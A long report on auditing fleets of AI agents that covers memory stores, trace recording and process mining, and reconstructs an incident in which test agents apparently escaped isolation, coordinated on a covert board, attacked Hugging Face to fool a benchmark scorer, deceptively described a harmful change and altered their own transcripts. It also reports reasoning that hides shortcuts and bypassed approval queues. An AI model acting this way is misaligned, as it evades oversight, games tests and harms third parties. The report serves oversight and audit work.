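GitHub also measured whether memory helped its customers. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. Positive feedback on comments from the code review agent rose from 75 to 77 percent with memory. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

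This is good evidence that the memory was useful, but it doesn't show how many entries were true. A gain of seven points could mean that memory helped seven changes in every hundred and harmed none, or that it helped ten and harmed three. False entries that no agent used would not affect the result. Developers might also merge a change that works without noticing that it follows a convention the agent made up. To measure accuracy, the company would have to draw a random sample of entries and have people who know the code check each fact and reason.

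Citations work well for code because an agent can reread the code to check what it remembers. A citation for customer knowledge usually points to something a person once said. An email from Norvik's accountant can prove that in March Norvik preferred monthly payment, but rereading it in September will not show whether that is still true. Judgments are even harder to cite. A judgment such as "this supplier's invoices need a closer look" may sum up dozens of small impressions, and no document contains the evidence for it.

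Copilot stores both facts about code and users' personal preferences, sometimes citing a quotation from the user as the source of a preference. According to GitHub, Copilot checks the facts against the current code but uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies.

### What administrators can view, export and delete

An auditor usually has to get a fleet's memories through an administrator, whose powers depend on the product. The entries below for Copilot Memory come from GitHub's documentation, and the others come from Ding and colleagues' June 2026 comparison of public documentation.

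| Memory | Who can view and delete it | Organization's control |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Memory, facts about code | Repository owners | Administrators decide whether to enable the feature. |
| Copilot Memory, user preferences | The user, and administrators on business plans | Administrators can also export preferences, for one user or in bulk. |
| ChatGPT | The user | The comparison describes only the user's controls. |
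| Microsoft Copilot | The user, partly by asking Copilot what it remembers | Organizational settings affect whether memory is available. |
| Claude Code | Anyone who can edit the files | Managed files can apply across an organization. |

Copilot's user preferences have the strongest administrative controls in this group, but they are probably less useful to an auditor than the shared facts about code. The documentation describes no way to export those facts, so an auditor might have to copy them by hand before they change.

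The evidence can also be split between organizations, because GitHub assigns each preference to the organization that is paying for the user's license at the time. A contractor who works for two companies can therefore have two sets of preferences, and each company's administrator controls only its own. Users on any plan can delete their own preferences, so an export shows only those that remained when it was made.

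An auditor needs to see an assistant's stored memory entries rather than ask it what it remembers, because its answer is generated text and may leave things out. ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps separately, so a user who deletes a memory may leave its source in place. This is bad for privacy, but it may help someone trace where the memory came from.

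Ding and colleagues found that public controls rarely show which older memories a new one came from, what permissions applied when the software wrote it, or which outside actions it influenced. An administrator can remove the June rule from a memory store with these gaps but cannot list the invoices that agents paid because of it.

### What automatic expiry does to a later audit

Entries in Copilot Memory expire after 28 days without use, though the countdown may restart when an agent validates and uses one. Expiry limits the harm from outdated entries, but it also changes which ones an auditor finds.

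The surviving entries are a biased sample. A false note that agents followed in March and then stopped using will be gone by May, while useful notes remain because agents keep renewing them. An auditor who checks the store in June could find nearly every entry correct and wrongly conclude that the same was true in March.

Renewal can also hide an entry's age. If each renewal overwrites the previous date, a note from January that agents confirm every week will never look more than a week old. An investigator would have no reason to search January's traces for the note's origin.

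Expiry is especially harmful in a store that also merges notes. Suppose the invoice company had kept the three original notes alongside the June rule. Agents would find the rule first and use it instead of the originals, so a 28-day limit on unused notes would delete the originals by 29 June. The false rule would survive because agents kept using it. Even if the software had recorded the rule's sources correctly during the merger, those sources would be gone.

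As with purged memory, the remedy is to move expired notes to an archive that only auditors can open. The payment record should also include the text of each note the agent retrieved, not just a pointer, because an agent may rewrite the note before anyone follows the pointer.

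## What monitoring tools record, and how widely they are used

A company can save the text of the notes an agent retrieves only if its software records that text while the agent works. Monitoring tools for agents mostly record by tracing, a method engineers already used to find slow or faulty steps in ordinary software. A trace made for that purpose may show exactly how long an agent took to make a payment but not how much it paid.

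### Spans, links and attributes

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, gives each span a name, a start and end time, a status and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. The span for the whole run has no parent. All the spans in a run carry the same trace identifier, so software can assemble them into a tree even if the work ran on several machines.

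Attributes are labeled values attached to a span, such as the model's name or the number of tokens it read. A span can also hold links to related spans. For example, a company could link the span in which an agent reads a memory note to the earlier run that wrote the note. The link would be useless once the company deleted the earlier run's trace.

The tree records which operations ran inside others, and the timestamps show their order. Neither records why one step followed another. If an agent opens a note and then makes a payment, the trace looks the same whether the agent relied on the note or ignored it.

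Spans exist only where someone has written code to create them. Some agent software has this code built in, and other software needs an add-on. A company can also record calls from outside the agent, for example at the gateway that payments pass through. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, compares logging methods partly by whether they record from inside or outside the agent. Code inside the agent's software can capture prompts and retrieved notes. A recorder at the gateway captures less, but it also records payments by agents that nobody set up for tracing.

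### The trace of one invoice

Suppose Norvik Paper sends an invoice for €4,060 with no order number. The agent reads the Norvik note, finds an open order for €4,000 and pays the full €4,060. With OpenTelemetry's names for the operations, the trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds | Some attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent` invoice-checker | 0.0–11.8 | Agent version 3.4 |
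| 2 | 1 | `chat` (a model call) | 0.0–1.9 | Model name, 3,100 tokens in, 45 out |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` read_invoice | 1.9–2.6 | Tool name, call identifier |
| 4 | 1 | `retrieval` supplier-notes | 4.1–4.4 | Name of the memory store |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool` find_order | 6.0–6.8 | Tool name, call identifier |
| 6 | 1 | `chat` | 6.8–10.9 | Model name, 4,800 tokens in, 210 out |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool` create_payment | 10.9–11.8 | Tool name, call identifier |

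The table leaves out two more model calls, which fill the gaps before spans 4 and 5.

An auditor can see from this trace that the agent searched the supplier notes, looked up an order and paid, all within 12 seconds, and that it made no recorded call to the supplier or an approver. The trace doesn't contain the order price, the amount paid, the text of the note or the prompt. If the company had also recorded each tool's inputs and outputs, the auditor could see that the agent paid €60, or 1.5 percent, more than the order price. The auditor still couldn't see why the agent accepted the difference, because it compared the prices inside a model call, and the trace has no separate span for that comparison.

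### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for operations and attributes, so that one company's software can interpret traces from another's. The conventions for generative AI cover creating and running an agent, calling a model, retrieving information and executing a tool. According to Wang (2026), they also covered planning and memory operations by October 2026. Wang's article, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, comes from TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, but a trace includes the version only if the developer supplies one.

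Monitoring tools do not record the content of the work by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tools not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user turns this on, because they may be sensitive and take up a lot of storage. The same applies to the arguments and results of tool calls, the search text sent to a memory store and the list of documents retrieved. A company that installs tracing with the default settings will therefore get roughly what is in the table above.

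A company that wants the content can put the text in the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers most suitable for testing or for small volumes of data. Or it can store the text separately and put a reference in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with sensitive or large data. Separate storage suits audits well because engineers can use the timings every day while only auditors can open the invoices and prompts. But the company then has to preserve both stores. If it deletes the text after 30 days, the reference in a year-old span no longer works. The April 2026 version of the specification also had no common format for these references, so each company had to invent its own.

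Even with recording turned on, the recorded text may be incomplete. The conventions let tools shorten long messages, and for retrieved documents they recommend recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, not the full text.

Traces may also be missing some tool calls. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic tracing doesn't cover. If the trace of a €7,000 payment contains no approval request, the agent may have skipped the request, or a developer may have forgotten to trace the approval tool.

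Popular coding agents differ in what they export. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, as of May 2026 GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor could export full traces, while OpenAI's Codex exported log events and summary statistics. Claude Code exported the same kinds of data as Codex, and also traces in a test version. Copilot leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless the user changes a setting.

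### Whether the conventions are stable

Published accounts disagree on whether OpenTelemetry's conventions for client spans, which cover calls to a model, are still experimental. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026), from a company that runs voice and chat agents, reported in March that they had left the experimental stage. OpenTelemetry's own specification still marked them as "Development" in April. Greptime (2026), a database company, found the same label in May and no public date for a stable version.

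Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June so that their maintainers could update them on their own schedule. The old address now holds only a notice of the move. Wang found that, as of 21 August, the new repository still carried the "Development" label and had no official release. The monthly summaries through October in *OpenTelemetry News* mention no stable release. The conventions are in use, but the project's own label is better evidence of their status than CallSphere's announcement.

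OpenTelemetry may have caused some of the confusion. Its 2025 blog post *AI Agent Observability* called a draft convention for agents "established and finalized" while promising further changes to it.

Field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions can change between versions, which matters to an auditor comparing traces from different months. Version 1.37, for instance, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer runs. OpenTelemetry also told existing tools to keep producing their old format by default and let users opt in to the new one, so two agents in the same fleet could use different names for the same field on the same day. A company should save the version of the conventions with each trace.

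Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of logs that the same name can mean different things in different logs. One team might record a `retrieval` span whenever an agent searches the supplier notes, and another only when the search finds something. An auditor who counted these spans would conclude that the first team's agents used memory more.

### Which audit questions a trace can answer

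Traces were designed for engineers, and they are most useful to an auditor for questions about what happened. The table shows what an ordinary trace contributes to answering each of the six audit questions and which extra fields would help.

| Question | With default settings | Fields an audit would need |
|---|---|---|
| What exists? | The agents, models and tools that ran with tracing on | Names and versions of all instruction files, skills and memory entries loaded; tool definitions and permissions |
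| Where did it come from? | At most, the agent's version | The session or person that wrote each instruction and entry, with the date |
| Why is it there? | Nothing | A link to the written reason or the failure behind it |
| Is it true? | Nothing | Tool arguments and results, and the text of retrieved entries |
| Does it govern what agents do? | The order of the steps | The exact prompt, model, software version and settings, so that someone can repeat the run without the instruction |
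| Is the evidence complete and unaltered? | Nothing reliable | A running number for each trace, the rules for sampling and deletion, and a hash that an outsider holds |

A file's version number is enough if the company keeps every old version. Otherwise the trace needs the text itself.

According to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI identify the software that ran but not who authorized it, and have no field for whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it. A company can add custom attributes for the approver, the approved amount and the limit in force that day. It should tie each approval to one payment, because a record that a manager clicked "approve" at 14:05 doesn't show which payment the manager approved if three were waiting.

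Wang and colleagues' survey of provenance distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supported it. Even a trace with every field in the table mainly covers what happened, so an auditor of the Norvik payment would still need an ablation to test what influenced it and recent Norvik invoices to check the evidence for it.

Auditors can check whether traces are complete more easily in accounting than in most work, because the bank keeps its own list of payments. If the bank made 10,000 payments for the company in May and the traces contain only 9,940, the auditor has 60 payments to investigate. An untraced agent or a person may have made them, or the logging software may have failed to record them. The auditor can check the list of agents in a similar way. If the model provider's bill includes usage that appears in no trace, some agents are running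 without tracing.

### Recovering a practice from many traces

No file records the habit of paying invoices up to 2 percent over the order price, so an auditor can find it only by comparing many runs. Process mining, an established way to do this, uses an event log to map how work proceeds. Each event in the log has a time, an activity and a case, such as one invoice.

The simplest map counts how often one activity directly follows another. For 1,000 invoices, it might look like this:

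| From | To | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | Find order | 1,000 |
| Find order | Pay | 930 |
| Find order | Query supplier | 70 |
| Query supplier | Pay | 70 |

Nothing in these records looks wrong. The auditor then uses the tool results to calculate the difference between each invoice and its order. Of the 930 invoices that went straight to payment, 610 matched the order exactly and 320 exceeded it by less than 2 percent. All 70 invoices that led to a query exceeded the order by more. The auditor can now see the unwritten tolerance, but only because the company recorded the amounts and the auditor thought to compare them.

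The next step is conformance checking, which compares the traces with the stated procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main families of techniques. One tests each trace against a set of rules. Another replays the trace on a model of the procedure and counts the steps that do not fit. The third finds the smallest set of changes that would turn the trace into a permitted one. All three can produce a fitness score for each trace and for the whole log.

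The overall score can hide a serious problem. Suppose the invoice procedure has four rules, one of which requires agents to query any price difference, and agents broke only that rule on the 320 invoices. If the score is the share of rules followed, each of those invoices scores 0.75 and each of the other 680 scores 1. The average is 0.92, even though agents broke the rule on 82 percent of the invoices to which it applied. An auditor should ask for a separate report of violations for each rule.

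### Studies that mine agents' traces

Agents complicate process mining because their traces contain free text and their steps vary. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) tested process mining on agents doing something close to office work. The team, from the business software company SAP, built four agents to take orders, manage stock, make drinks and handle refunds for an imaginary coffee shop. Eighteen practitioners, including consultants, process managers and enterprise architects, used the agents for an hour and produced 371 traces. Some contained failures that the researchers had induced, such as hallucinations and endless loops.

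The researchers converted the traces into a standard format that existing process-mining software can read. It records prompts, model calls, tool calls, handovers between agents, costs and any written reasoning. The resulting map showed, for example, that the order agent handed work to the inventory agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times. The practitioners then spent half an hour using dashboards to look for policy violations, unusual costs and variations in behavior.

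The study shows that ordinary process-mining tools can handle agents' traces from a business process. It evaluated how useful the practitioners found the dashboards, so it is weak evidence of how many violations an auditor would catch. All four agents used GPT-4.1, and 11 of the 18 participants were beginners with AI or had no experience with it. SAP also has a commercial interest in tools for managing business processes.

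Other researchers use the maps to look for variation. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) treats each run as an event log and searches for points where runs of the same agent split into different paths. It also uses a language model to read the agent's code and instructions and help explain the split. In the invoice fleet, runs would split where an agent chooses between paying and querying the supplier. An auditor could then check whether the prompt mentions that choice. If it does not, the practice came from somewhere else.

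*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces traces to compact maps of states and transitions, which it uses to predict failures and an agent's next step. Building a map takes milliseconds, so a company could make a new one every day and look for changes. The method learns from what agents did, without examples of forbidden behavior, so if the fleet has always paid small overcharges, the map will include this as a normal step. A daily comparison would reveal when a habit began or changed, but would not reveal one that existed from the start.

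An agent can skip a step and still get the correct result. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent answers the same question about code correctly but looks up the relevant material in only one. A test of the answers would pass both runs. AgentLTL instead checks the order and details of the tool calls against formal rules. An auditor could use such a rule to identify every payment an agent made without first finding an order, including payments that were correct.

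*One Step at a Time* (2026) also separates correct answers that agents reached by following a written procedure from those they reached by bypassing it. It counts a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. This low threshold avoids penalizing agents for skipping tools they don't need when a procedure has branches. It would be too low for an audit of payments. If the expected tools are "read invoice", "find order", "request approval" and "pay", an agent that only reads the invoice and pays it has called half of them and passes.

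### Letting a model read the traces

Process mining needs a fixed set of activities, but agents' messages do not come with one. For example, "Shall I go ahead?" and "Please confirm the payment" are the same step in different words. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model read all the collected sessions, write a shared list of activities and label each turn with one of them. Software then builds the workflow graph from the labels. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups model calls that share a system prompt, so those calls do not need this labeling.

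A model can also summarize each run in a few sentences and sort the summaries into groups. This can reveal a practice nobody had thought to look for, such as agents asking suppliers to resend invoices at the end of the month. But grouping can only reveal details that the summaries include. If an agent pays an invoice with a 1.5 percent overcharge and the summary reads only "matched the invoice to an order and paid it", grouping won't reveal the overcharge. A company should therefore calculate amounts and dates with ordinary software and use a model only for the text.

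A model's mistakes matter most when the auditor is looking for something rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 invoices involve an improper payment, and a model that reads the traces catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It will flag 45 improper payments and 199 proper ones, so more than four in five of its flags will be false. A person can review those 244 traces in a few days instead of reading all 10,000. The five improper payments the model misses are a bigger problem, because an auditor who read 300 of the unflagged traces at random would have only about a 14 percent chance of finding any of them.

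The company can estimate how much the model misses by planting cases whose answers it already knows. If the model catches 90 of 100 planted improper payments, it probably catches between 82 and 95 percent of similar cases. The result does not extend to practices unlike the planted ones. Measuring the model's accuracy on another kind of text, such as instruction files or memory entries, cannot replace this test.

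AgentLTL warns that a model acting as reviewer can make different errors each time, whereas a fixed rule gives the same result on the same trace. An auditor could sensibly use a model to search for possible practices, then write a rule for each one and count its matches across all the traces. The auditor would report the counts from the rules, which another auditor could repeat.

### Written reasoning as partial evidence

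Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some traces include it. The practitioners in the SAP study considered access to this reasoning an important requirement for governing agents. It seems to be the best available explanation of why an agent did something, but a model can leave out the real reason.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An auditor who counted shortcuts only by reading the reasoning would have seen a sharp drop, although the model was not necessarily taking fewer of them. Google cites this run as an example of why it does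 not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was one training run, and the percentages do not apply to other models or to work like paying invoices. But a company that buys a model usually cannot check how the developer trained it, so it cannot know how much the model's reasoning leaves out. That amount may also change when the company upgrades to a new model. If mentions of a shortcut then disappear from the traces, the company should check the tool calls before concluding that the shortcut has stopped.

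The 11.2 percent shows that even without any penalty, the model sometimes took a shortcut and did not mention it. So an agent's failure to mention a note or habit is poor evidence that it did not rely on one. A mention is more useful because it gives the auditor something to test. If an agent writes that a €60 difference is "within tolerance", the auditor can search the instruction files and memory stores for a tolerance. If the search finds a note, the auditor can run an ablation to see whether removing it changes the payments. If it finds nothing, the auditor can replay the invoice with larger differences to see where the agent stops paying.

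### How many organizations monitor their agents

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell related services, and they measure plans and opinions more than working systems. Wang, Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte, *State of AI in the Enterprise*, in which 74 percent of surveyed companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and only 21 percent reported having a mature model for governing them. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first is a forecast and the second describes the present. Deloitte also advises companies on governance, so it benefits if they think theirs is inadequate. And because the companies rated themselves, one with a written policy might call its governance mature even if it had no traces of what its agents did.

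The other figure concerns monitoring more directly. According to a post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, the software company Elastic found that 85 percent of organizations plan to monitor their language models and 8 percent have finished setting this up. The figure is second-hand, Elastic sells monitoring software, and an organization that has not finished may still trace its most important agents. The finding suggests that plans are well ahead of practice, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many organizations could produce a trace for an auditor.

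An organization that has monitoring tools may still be unable to audit its agents' practices. Adoption of OpenTelemetry's conventions is uneven, according to a talk at Observability Summit North America (2026), a conference on monitoring software. A company can truthfully report that it monitors its agents even if it records only timings and token counts.

None of these percentages measures how many organizations can list all their agents, how many record what those agents read and did, or how long they keep the records. A survey could collect evidence instead of opinions by picking one payment from six months ago and asking the company to produce the trace, the prompt in use that day and the text of every note the agent retrieved. A company with 30-day retention would fail this test even if it had good dashboards, and so would one that had kept every span but never turned on content recording.

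## What investigators could reconstruct from real fleets

A company with complete traces still has to work out from them how its agents operate. The most detailed public attempt followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

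In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### Practices that nobody designed

OpenAI gave the agents no rules for working together, because they were not supposed to meet. Over about four days they developed their own.

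Agents began their messages with "zz". The investigators think they did so because the usual tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. After the prefix, messages often had a label such as "ASK" or "ANSWER" and the names of the sender and recipient. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Some agents became managers. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received a task that originated with this manager. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent.

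The investigators could trace the origin of one practice, the personal mailbox, almost hour by hour. An agent created the first mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, found the main list too long and made its own. Eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes another agent had looked at it and copied the idea. An auditor who saw only the final state of the board would probably have assumed that one agent invented the practice.

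Agents also adopted words for managing shared resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, STOP to end an activity, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a file or task. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate.

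The words did not always work. One agent allowed others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. These cases show that the conventions could change what agents did, but they don't show how often agents obeyed them.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

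Similar conventions could develop in an invoice fleet's memory store. Suppose an agent writes "HOLD Norvik" while checking a bank account number and then never removes the line. Other agents may stop paying Norvik, even though nobody in the accounts department decided they should.

On 6 July, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built two more boards. The founder of the main one did not know about the others. The erasure was in effect an accidental test of whether the practice depended on the agents' saved notes. The practice returned without any surviving notes, so its cause probably lay in the models' training or in the tasks and tools, and clearing the store could not remove it.

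### The evidence and the cost of reading it

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

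The investigators matched messages to transcripts, so they could see who wrote each message, who read it and what the readers did next. But the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, which ordinary tracing software would have recorded, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. In about 139,000 tests of this method, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

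The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment and used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, not counting salaries.

Invoice traces are much shorter. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens and the cost rises in proportion to length, the same analysis of a 15,000-token invoice trace would cost about $1.50, or $15,000 for a month's 10,000 invoices. A company might pay that after a serious loss, but it would probably want a cheaper method for routine checks.

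### Checking that nothing important was missing

OpenAI chose which transcripts to hand over, so the investigators needed to know how much they were missing. They took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | None yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, 3 had a known author |
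| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Of 100 sampled messages, 99 had a known author |

OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. When it repeated the check on a larger sample, it estimated that these transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected with a simple search for any agent that had touched the board.

In the final check, an AI agent matched 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more only to a particular agent. It could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 percent of that activity, because many had gaps. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the share with a known author could be as low as 95 percent,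 and the share with a recorded action as low as 86 percent.

The check started from messages on one board, so it could not detect conversations held elsewhere or agents that read the board without posting. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95 percent of the unapproved communication through the package store. Agents had also exchanged some files through outside services.

With fuller evidence, the investigators corrected some of the earlier findings. They had first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the fleet's projects. From more transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the manager that had sent out hundreds of assignments. They also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, so a company should keep its logs where its agents cannot change them.

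If an accounts department checks its traces against the bank's list of payments, it should do so before anyone interprets the traces. Traces selected by searching for trouble may omit the people or agents that organized the trouble.

### AI agents as investigators

At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one reader more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

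These analysis agents were often unreliable. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier could not reliably separate two kinds of cheating, so the investigators merged the categories.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent had proposed a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and given it an innocent description. The first analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The same error could occur in an audit of an invoice fleet if a model accepted a payment as authorized because another agent had written "approved".

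Spot checks caught some mistakes but were slow. The messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding transcript, and the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages in which the main points were often hard to find. The investigators thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

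The investigators also had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was honest, since about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected any. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk of dishonesty, but not of ordinary mistakes.

### Reasons and false beliefs

The agents' written reasoning gave investigators evidence about motives that a list of actions would have lacked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

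They based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An analysis agent found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since records of other runs could also reveal how the scorer worked. An agent with either motive would have downloaded much the same data, so Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have distinguished the two motives.

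Much of the fleet's effort was based on a mistaken belief about scoring. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, but within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the correct answers. The paper introducing ExploitGym led the agents to conclude that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

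The agents kept repeating this belief to one another, and nothing on the board contradicted it. The investigators had to know how OpenAI had configured the test before they could recognize the mistake. An auditor likewise has to check the Norvik note against recent invoices, even if many traces rely on it.

A false belief could also spread quickly. One agent noticed a similar interval between two waves of machine restarts and predicted when the next wave would come. It persuaded other agents to hurry their plans, but no restart came at the predicted time. In a few days, these agents showed the kind of "superstitious learning" that Levitt and March described as taking an organization years of experience.

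OpenAI held most of this evidence throughout, but good records help only once someone reads them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realize that its own models had carried out the attack.

### Questions outside the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

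These omissions limit what anyone can say about where the fleet's practices came from. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and one of its researchers told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations. The habit of looking for other agents may therefore be older than any message on the board. The investigators could show how mailboxes spread in July but not why so many agents were ready to cooperate.

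The investigators also could not rerun the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Without it, nobody could replay a run with one message removed to see whether the agent would still have joined the attack. Before the investigation, METR had called for outside researchers to have access to the models, complete transcripts, staff and training data. In August they got staff interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but not the main model or the training data.

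OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

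The setting was also unusual: the agents were taking a hacking test, many had impossible tasks, and some could run for days. An agent that processes invoices has a task it can finish and little reason to seek help from other agents. The methods of investigation are likely to carry over to office work better than the particular practices, though office agents with a shared memory store would already have a way to communicate.

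### Reports from ordinary fleets

Evidence from everyday fleets comes mostly from people describing their own systems, so outsiders have not checked it. It concerns smaller failures that are probably much more common.

Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, runs a fleet of coding agents that share a catalog of skills. Each session used to inherit a copy of the catalog through a setting in its environment, transform it and pass it on, so the copy drifted over time. Jarmak replaced it with a file whose hash every session checks on loading, which prevents a repeat. Her account explains how the catalog changed, but not which earlier sessions worked from a wrong copy or whether their results suffered.

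In the same fleet, a file contained 35 review rules, but its header and the skill that used it still listed 29. Another document gave three different counts of the same library. Nobody had set up a check for such discrepancies. A program can quickly recount the rules, but the mismatch alone does not show which six were new, who added them or whether anyone had reviewed them. Jarmak does not report any harm from these errors. Another of Jarmak's instruction files is easier to audit because each prohibition names the kind of incident it prevents.

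A more serious fault involved permissions. Jarmak had built a queue to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but an audit found ways around it. Some scripts carried on without approval if a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation that the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could report that an approval step existed while an action bypassed it. An auditor of the invoice fleet should switch off the approval service in a test copy and check whether a €6,000 payment still goes through.

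Jarmak also examined 1,705 passages of written reasoning from 199 traces. None named the two tools that the agents used most. In 65 passages, an agent said it intended to find references to a piece of code, but it never followed through with the tool built for that purpose. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed the fleet's most common actions and wrongly expected the agents to use the reference-finding tool.

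Records can also miss changes to the instructions themselves. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) includes an audit of a working system with four ways to write to its store of skills. Only one of the four recorded a change's expected effect in the system's ledger. The file that recorded the store's size was also inconsistent about which snapshot it described, so the study makes no claim about how the store had drifted. An auditor can find gaps like these by listing every way to change an instruction, making a harmless test change through each, and checking whether it appears in the log.

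Rules may move out of view. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* tracked one project's rules for 41 days. After the main instruction file had grown from 916 to 3,543 words, the developer limited its size, and it shrank to 1,435 words. Meanwhile, rules moved into skills and folder-specific files. The total rose from 4,921 to 15,122 words, even though the developer cut it by about a third along the way. By the end, the main file held less than a tenth of the rules, and someone who tracked only that file after the limit would have thought the project was simplifying its instructions.

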